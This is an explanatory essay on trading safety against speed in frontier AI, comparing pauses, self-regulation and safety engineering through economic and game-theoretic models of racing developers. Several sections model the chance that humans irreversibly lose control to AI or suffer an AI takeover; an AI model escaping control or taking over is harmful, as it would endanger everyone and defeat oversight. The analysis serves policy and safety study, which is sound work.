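# Safety against speed in AI development: slowing down, self-regulation and safety engineering compared

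## Three ways to trade safety against speed

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They compete to release better models, and each must decide how much testing and how many safeguards a new model needs. Testing takes time, and safeguards cost money and can make a model slower or less useful. Part of the danger falls on people who have no say in the decision, so the decision is a matter of public policy as well as business. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that leaders of rival American firms soon voiced support. Each firm may still reason that a rival will press ahead if it holds back.

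Slowing, or pacing, means deliberately making capabilities improve more slowly. Under self-regulation, developers set their own safety standard and judge whether they meet it. Safety engineering covers the design, proof and testing methods that make a system safer at a given level of capability. Its most ambitious programmes aim for mathematical proof.

### The frontier between safety and speed

The three approaches can be compared on a graph with speed of development on one axis and safety on the other. With the methods known today, each speed allows some maximum level of safety, and a line through these maximums slopes downward. On this line, which economists call a Pareto frontier, gaining more of one good means giving up some of the other. Slowing down moves a developer along the line, toward less speed and more safety. Safety engineering pushes the line outward, so that the same speed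 comes with more safety. Self-regulation leaves the choice of point to the developer. It is compatible with slowing down, since a company can pause voluntarily, and with any amount of safety engineering. A careless developer sits below the line and could become safer without slowing down by adopting known good practice.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same frontier to individual design choices, with performance in place of speed. For example, making an AI agent explain its reasoning in a form people can read might make it slower. The usual way to expand the frontier is to improve the safe design's performance, so that developers give up less by choosing it. What they give up, whether money, time or performance, is commonly called the safety tax.

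The case for slowing down assumes that delay makes AI development safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a frontier laboratory and concluded that extra time is valuable only if the safety research done in that time improves protection. If the research is productive, a short delay adds a lot of safety. If it is weak, a developer gives up speed for very little. Nobody has measured which of these holds.

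### What gets slower

People who argue about slowing AI often mean different things by it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) included slowing progress in general, shifting people and money away from the riskiest work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. These all slow development, the making of more capable models. A company or government can instead slow deployment, the release of a model that already exists, or adoption, the rate at which customers put it to use. Holding back a release keeps a model away from customers who would misuse it, but it doesn't prevent the model from causing harm from inside the company's own systems or stop the company from training a successor.

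A pause, or moratorium, stops development for a time. Gan distinguishes two sources of hazard, which a pause and a slowdown affect differently. Step hazard comes from each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. It depends on how far the frontier moves, however long the move takes. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. Slower progress leaves the step hazard of reaching a given capability unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to build up. If development later resumes and reaches the same capability, any lasting gain in safety has to come from what people do with the extra months.

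This matters for the details of actual proposals. Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70 and 25 percent in its example, which leaves 5 percent for capability research
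- a lag of, for example, nine months on the models a company may use for its own AI research
- a cap on risk, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors as judges

In the pause as described, no computing power goes to safety research, so Gan also studied a version in which the freed research capacity goes to safety.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm is about to release a product with a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost 200 million. The firm would bear 20 million of this, and other people would bear the remaining 180 million. The 180 million is an externality, the part of a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. Six months of testing would halve the chance of the accident and cost the firm 6 million in lost profit. If the delay costs nobody else anything, the total cost to society is also 6 million.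 An engineering method would halve the chance for 2 million, with no delay.

Halving the chance lowers it from 10 percent to 5 percent. That reduction is worth 10 million to society (5 percent of 200 million) and 1 million to the firm (5 percent of 20 million).

| Measure (millions) | Cost | Gain to society | Net for society | Gain to the firm | Net for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of testing | 6 | 10 | +4 | 1 | −5 |
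| Engineering method | 2 | 10 | +8 | 1 | −1 |

The firm chooses neither, although either would be a net benefit to society. This is the basic argument against leaving the choice to developers. It doesn't assume that anyone is reckless, because the firm has correctly worked out what is best for itself.

If the firm is liable for the whole 200 million, its gain from either measure rises to 10 million, and it buys the method. It does not add the testing, because halving the remaining 5 percent chance would save 5 million but cost 6 million. A delay that would be worth its cost on its own may therefore not be worth it once the firm has a good engineering method. The firm would buy the method even without full liability, as long as its share of the damage exceeded 40 million, whereas testing on its own is worthwhile only above 120 million. If engineers brought the cost of the method below 1 million,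 the firm would buy it without any change in the law.

The example simplifies reality in a few important ways. A firm with assets of 30 million cannot pay for a 200 million accident whatever the courts decide, so it values the method at 1.5 million at most and still declines it. The example also assumes that somebody knows the 10 percent, and it leaves out competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into discounting (a preference for earlier rewards), the hazard externality, and a contest part, which comes from the value of beating a rival. The example contains only the externality. With a rival in the market, six months of testing could cost the firm much more than 6 million while costing society as a whole less, since some customers would buy from the rival, which would earn the profit.

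### The best case for each strategy

Grace begins her case for slowing AI development by arguing that technological restraint is common. She lists technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics despite their apparent economic value, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, and infers that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think. She also thinks that even a year or two of delay is very valuable, because safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift fast enough to make longer delays possible. She argues that rivals have no reason to race for a technology that is likely enough to destroy everyone, though this depends heavily on the odds.

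Grace's list is better evidence that restraint happens than that it is wise. It includes a ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She guesses that some near-term slowing of AI would help, but says she could go either way. She also leaves open an objection about timing. If a developer can delay for only a limited time, and safety research works better on more advanced models, the developer may do best to save the delay for later.

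In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which the law allows experiments with new technology unless there is a strong reason against them. Remedies come mostly after harm occurs, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection, alongside voluntary standards and other "soft law". He argues that people discover both failures and their cures by trial and error. In his view, a regulator who demands proof of safety in advance blocks inventions and still misses the harms that nobody predicted.

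Thierer accepts strict advance controls where harms are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He includes autonomous weapons in that class but thinks the vast majority of AI falls outside it. So he and Grace disagree less about general principles than about whether frontier models belong among the exceptions. Liability after the fact gives a firm good incentives when the firm can pay for the damage, and people can learn from trial and error when the errors are small enough to recover from. These conditions hold for most software but not for a catastrophe.

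Holden Karnofsky offers a different defence of rules that companies write for themselves, focusing on if-then commitments, in which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared the early commitments to the first version of a software product. They were vague and thinly justified, as several of them stated, but a company could try them, notice problems and revise them. Because mature risk management might take decades to develop, he doubted both halting AI until it exists and leaving AI without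 rules until then. Legislatures can't easily revise laws in this way, because every amendment reopens a political fight. He suggested that laws might require things like outside audits and leave the details to companies.

Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also conceded that companies had so far published few revisions. A further difficulty with the argument is that a company free to tighten a rule when it learns something can also loosen it when a competitor catches up.

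Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, sees safety as something that progress achieves. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he notes that the first cars had no seat belts and that many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. Engineers fixed such problems after people had been hurt, and over the twentieth century societies came to expect more of this work to be done before release. Crawford welcomes that change and wants AI developers to identify risks eagerly and solve them. He does not want safety to become a means of stopping the technology, as he thinks it did with nuclear power.

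In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who directs the KIRA Center, a think tank on AI risks, also rejected the idea that society must choose between progress and safety. They called for a large research effort on trustworthy AI, whose funding they described as tiny next to the billions spent on making AI more powerful. But they did not expect research to be enough. They considered voluntary commitments insufficient, wanted governments to track the chips developers need for training and to require outside evaluations, and thought a temporary global slowdown might become necessary. Safety engineering moves the frontier only if someone funds it, which the firm in the worked example would not do.

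### When to write the rules

Each strategy runs into the Collingridge dilemma, a problem of timing that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Thierer quotes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Rules written early lack evidence, but waiting for evidence gives opposing interests time to become entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that these interests form because the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread over everyone. Once the harms are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

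The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The dilemma can sometimes be managed. The law review article counts civil aviation, and more controversially nuclear power, as successes of risk control, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. It finds control harder where a technology causes harm in new ways or has diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits this description rather well, although it resembles nuclear power in the small number of organisations working at the frontier. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma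 of control* (2018), stress a neglected part of his advice, to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one.

Slowing development helps with the dilemma if evidence about harms accumulates over time, but helps much less if, as Thierer believes, people learn about them mainly by using the technology. Companies can adopt their own rules early and change them easily, but the people who later revise those rules are among the entrenched interests. Engineers who want to prove a system safe need a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and they can write one only for harms that someone has already thought of.

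### What the evidence can show

Economic and game-theoretic models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. The 40 million threshold in the worked example is one such conclusion, not an estimate of how likely a real accident is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that how models of competition apply to real development depends on the conditions they represent. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Experiments and surveys record what people choose or say, but usually the stakes are small and the participants are not running a company.

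Case histories of other technologies can show that a pause or effective self-regulation is possible. They are few, and the memorable ones may not be typical. Statistical studies can better separate cause from coincidence, particularly where a rule affects some firms and not similar others (a natural experiment), but they need accidents frequent enough to analyze, and they come from industries unlike AI. Engineering results show how well a safeguard works and how much of a burden it imposes on a particular system under particular tests. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence about self-regulation, but it covers a handful of firms over a few years, and much of the record comes from the firms themselves.

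All of this is indirect for the gravest risks. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that the concern was about future AI systems, so researchers had no incidents to study and no statistics for estimating their frequency. Researchers also can't wait for those statistics if the catastrophe would be as large as advocates of slowing down fear.

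## Economic models of how fast to go

Economists who study the pace of AI have no accident statistics to work from, so they have mostly built models. In the simplest ones, a single decision-maker, called the social planner, sets the pace for everyone by weighing the benefits of having a technology sooner against the danger it brings. The answers range from decades of gradual adoption to an almost immediate launch, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

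### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If so, a disaster arrives at a random date, and every sector then using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can switch back and others are stuck with it. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. A sector should switch when

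today's gain in output > (chance of a disaster per year) × (chance of getting stuck) × (loss from being stuck)

The right-hand side shrinks as people grow more confident, so the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first and the others follow.

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should, after some date, spread more slowly. Its potential damage grows along with its capabilities, and because more of its benefits lie in the future, a short delay gives up relatively little. This holds only if the damage in a stuck sector is larger than the technology's benefits there. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement can justify faster adoption.

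In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. They also assumed that half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60 years. Learning is slow in this example, since 40 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

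In the model, people learn as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology, which builds in a reason to wait. Thierer instead assumes that people learn by using the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman grant that early adoption may help with learning. Their model is also about adoption. The technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the result does not directly show whether to slow development.

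In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a social media platform, for example, can profit from disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected harm its firms ignore, would correct this, but the regulator would have to know that harm for each sector. A single tax rate for all sectors gives the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most harm to society are also the ones whose firms suffer most. Otherwise the regulator can do better by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. They prove that some such ban is better than no regulation, but a regulator can't learn from the proof which sectors to bar or for how long.

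### Growth against extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) models AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of human extinction. A planner decides how many years to run it before stopping. The best number of years depends heavily on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by the growth rate. It also carries the yearly chance of losing all those later years. The planner should stop when these balance:

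value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much the curvature of utility matters. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 8 percent a year, at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth five years of consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth eight years of consumption. If utility is logarithmic, a fairly gentle curvature, this takes 37.5 years, by which time consumption is 20 times higher and the total risk of extinction is 31 percent. With stronger curvature (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), utility has an upper limit, and the planner stops after five years, at a total risk of 5 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the planner would not start in either case.

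Rich people gain little from more consumption and lose a great deal by dying. Longer life changes the tradeoff because the potential gain, like the potential loss, is then measured in years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Jones's planner tolerates a much higher total risk if AI can reduce mortality.

### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom asks what timing would be best for the people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He compares them to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

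(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. This figure compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't the risk that Bostrom would accept if waiting could lower it. It also leans on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 33 percent.

When the launch can wait, more lives are lost with each year of waiting, but the launch becomes safer. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is a single-digit number of years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and almost no progress means waiting adds little safety. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would also be much better than life now.

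Bostrom then separates the time before AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) exists from the time after. He expects researchers to make rapid progress on safety once they have the real system to study, with diminishing returns after a year or so. So his planner often moves quickly to AGI and then pauses for months or a few years before deploying it. When safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing them and to wait if it fails. He adds that the tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

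Much of the advice to hurry before AGI depends on a burst of safety progress afterward, which is plausible but still a guess. The analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only existing people, and Bostrom stressed when he posted it to an online forum that it left out other important factors in choosing the best timeline. Even people who consider only themselves may reach a different answer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that a representative individual would spend heavily on reducing extinction risk and would in some cases prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

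### Risk from standing still

In Jones's model, the planner can be safe by switching AI off, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Growth can then lower the risk of catastrophe by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

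This argument concerns state hazard. Their treatment of step hazard, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is more mixed. Running a dangerous experiment earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, while never running it avoids that risk. But going faster adds risk if the monthly danger rises more than in proportion to speed. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger, the total risk doubles, because development takes half as long.

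An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), examined a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together. A race at the AI frontier isn't sector-neutral, since protective technology elsewhere may not keep up, so the result is a better argument against general stagnation than against slowing frontier AI.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the planner should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk. Differences in background risk explain much of the disagreement about how long to wait. A person with 40 years to live faces a background risk of about 2.5 percent a year. For a planner who cares only about the survival of the species, the background risk is the risk of human extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, this planner should keep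 waiting even when safety progress is much slower, and so should launch far later.

### How Gan's takeoff model works

Gan applies this kind of comparison to the "takeoff period", which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

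In the model, computing power doubles every six months. A laboratory moving at full speed uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period. It grows at a rate equal to the current model's research productivity times the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the rate. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Progress is slow at first, and the laboratory raises capability from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months.

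Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by 0.086 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent share of computing power. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Putting all computing power into safety research raises the share twentyfold but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate, the chance per month of catastrophe given that it hasn't happened yet:

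hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−*S*)

The hazard halves each time *S* rises by 0.69, which takes about eight months at the usual rate. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Three quarters of that cumulative hazard comes from the last three months.

The effect of slower research on the arrival date follows from the growth of computing power. Because pace depends on the square root, research capacity doubles every twelve months. Crossing the capability range takes a fixed total of research, so a lower share has to run for longer. For a research share of *x* percent, the arrival date *T* in months satisfies

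2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

When *x* is 25, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, and *T* is 22.1. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the same figure.

| Research share | Arrival (months) | Arrival if computing power did not grow (months) |
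|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| 12.5% | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 7.7% | 30.0 | 45.9 |

Delaying progress by a full year requires cutting research computing from 50 percent to 7.7 percent. A modest limit would therefore cause little delay if computing power keeps growing this fast.

### What a month of delay is worth

The knowledge gained during a month's pause lowers all the hazard still to come, and Gan writes the net saving as

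value of a month = *m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A pause of twelve months at that point lowers cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This calculation assumes that the laboratory afterwards resumes at the pace it would otherwise have had.

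The value of pausing falls as development advances, and after month 15.9 it is negative. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability computing into safety research during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it gives everything to customers.

Delay can also add risk earlier than that if safety research achieves nothing, because *m* is then zero and delay only adds state hazard. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring laboratories to do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the delay it causes comes near the end.

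In Gan's scenario, an early pause can help even when safety research is useless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves faster through the most dangerous levels and spends less time at each. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If the hazard rises faster than speed, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it might, moving faster could add more risk than it removes, so it would be unwise to base a policy on this result.

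The best time for a pause depends on how safety research changes as models improve. If research productivity stays constant, Gan finds it best to pause at once. If the laboratory moves its computing power from capability work to safety research for a year and then follows its original development path, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. The AI Futures Project prefers to have the extra time late, when smarter AI can help with the safety work, and Bostrom similarly prefers a pause after AGI. Gan also finds a later start best, at month 9.2, in a version where research productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge loses its value. But waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. In these scenarios, pausing and using the freed computing power for safety matters far more than exactly when the pause starts.

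### A cap on hazard or a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly hazard below a cap without delaying development so long that a foreign rival takes the lead. The limit on delay is twelve months, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The cap is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

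Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the cap, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development plus the permitted delay allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, the promises to stay under the cap and within the permitted delay cannot both be kept, whatever order the work is done in.

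Gan also constructs a plan that does keep both promises. For a year the laboratory puts everything into safety research. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the laboratory can then follow the original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither a working plan nor a proof that none exists. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces the loss to 4.1 percent of five-year value, though customers still lose about half of the value of the first two years.

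A regulator that can keep only one promise has to choose between fixing the arrival date and fixing the risk. A rule that sets compute shares or the length of a pause fixes the arrival date, so the risk depends on how well safety research works. A hazard cap fixes the risk and lets the arrival date vary. In one simulation, the cap causes exactly the permitted year of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival would probably drop the cap well before 52 months had passed.

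A monthly cap also allows more danger than it may appear to, because staying at this cap for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's plans carry much less risk because their hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

Someone also has to measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees, but it concedes that their judgments would be subjective, that companies would pressure them, and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can more easily check what share of its computing power a company devotes to safety, but safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so the group would instead require companies to publish whatever they do with that share.

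### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. With the same proportional cut in hazard, the twelve-month pause would lower a 5 percent risk to a little under 2 percent, a drop of about 3 percentage points instead of 35.

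The 40 percent figure was the AI Futures Project's guess at the risk under a regime of outside risk assessment. Gan treated that regime as a twelve-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research that would make such a pause end at 40 percent. So the fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, and the 0.117 value of a first month depends on it. The required productivity of 0.57 is a fraction of the productivity Gan fitted, and a regulator can't yet tell whether actual productivity is above or below that requirement.

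Other inputs are also assumptions, including the square-root returns to computing power and the even split between state and step hazard. The baseline assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continues, late delay becomes more valuable because the knowledge gained still provides protection after takeoff.

Both Gan papers are preprints from November 2026, so other economists have had little time to check them. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and takes responsibility for the result. The algebra is easier to trust than the forecasts because anyone can verify the delay formula by hand. The formula would still hold if the 75 percent figure were badly wrong, as long as computing power grows steadily and its returns follow the square root. The model also assumes that the laboratory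 obeys the rule, and it represents the rival only by a fixed deadline.

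## Models of competing developers

Unlike a planner, a company that slows down might lose out to a rival. Economists therefore also model AI development as a game, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Every developer may still be worse off in an equilibrium than if they had all chosen differently.

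### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

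Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* a little gets a better chance of winning, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. For *n* teams, the two effects balance when

*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*

The left side is the gain from cutting safety by one unit. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. The right side is the team's chance of winning without the cut. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. The teams gain nothing from this extra risk, because they all choose the same safety level and each has the same chance of winning as if they had all been perfectly safe.

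More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go below the leader's safety level by the full size of the gap. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is the gap divided by *e*. If the two are close, the leader can afford almost no safety. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

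| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but which of those two is riskier depends on the parameters. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams run a 56 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent risk if all capabilities are public. Adding teams can reduce the danger when capabilities are private and matter much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to skimp on safety.

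Lower enmity always helps, and sharing the prize is one way to lower it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to this model, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety level is 0.3. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they all value fairly highly (a donation enmity of 0.2), the leader's safety level rises to 0.54. They found that firms often gain from joining the pledge, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They also noted that a firm rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

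### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1.

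There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow as the leader moves further past the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. This is a state hazard, so a leader that stops above the threshold remains exposed until safety catches up. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's capability advances.

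Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies in this game, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. A pacing firm hurries to catch up when it is behind, but when it leads, it stops at some distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance together at speed *g*, without risk.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, profits grow at *g* times that. Racing together therefore brings extra growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and both firms prefer pacing only if *λ* is higher than this. A leader whose rival will race regardless faces a harder choice. Holding back to speed *g* costs it (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, because the rival's capability keeps rising either way. So the hazard has two cutoffs:

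lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)*α*

In an invented example, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 10 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 6 percent, and safety advances half as fast as capability can. The cutoffs are then 2 and 5 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
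| 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. In a numerical example from the paper, a small leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival races throughout, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make racing its best reply. Public commitments by several firms at once might change what each expects of the others, which is probably the best argument for voluntary restraint in this model.

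Pacing is also easier to begin early. When safety is far behind capability, waiting for it to catch up means too much lost growth and continued exposure to risk, so the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy.

### What voluntary restraint depends on

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but real firms disagree about it. A firm that believed the hazard was below the lower cutoff would have no reason to pace, whatever the true hazard. As in the earlier worked example, the model also counts only a firm's own losses, so a disaster that killed strangers and left the company in business would add little to the hazard. Mutual restraint is most likely for catastrophes that would destroy the developers along with everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms care at all about losses to society.

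Restraint also depends on whether firms can see each other's models. In the middle range, the threat that a rival will respond by racing forever can keep each firm pacing. But companies have internal models that rivals can't observe. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study a version in which a model becomes visible, and starts to bring in profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival races in response.

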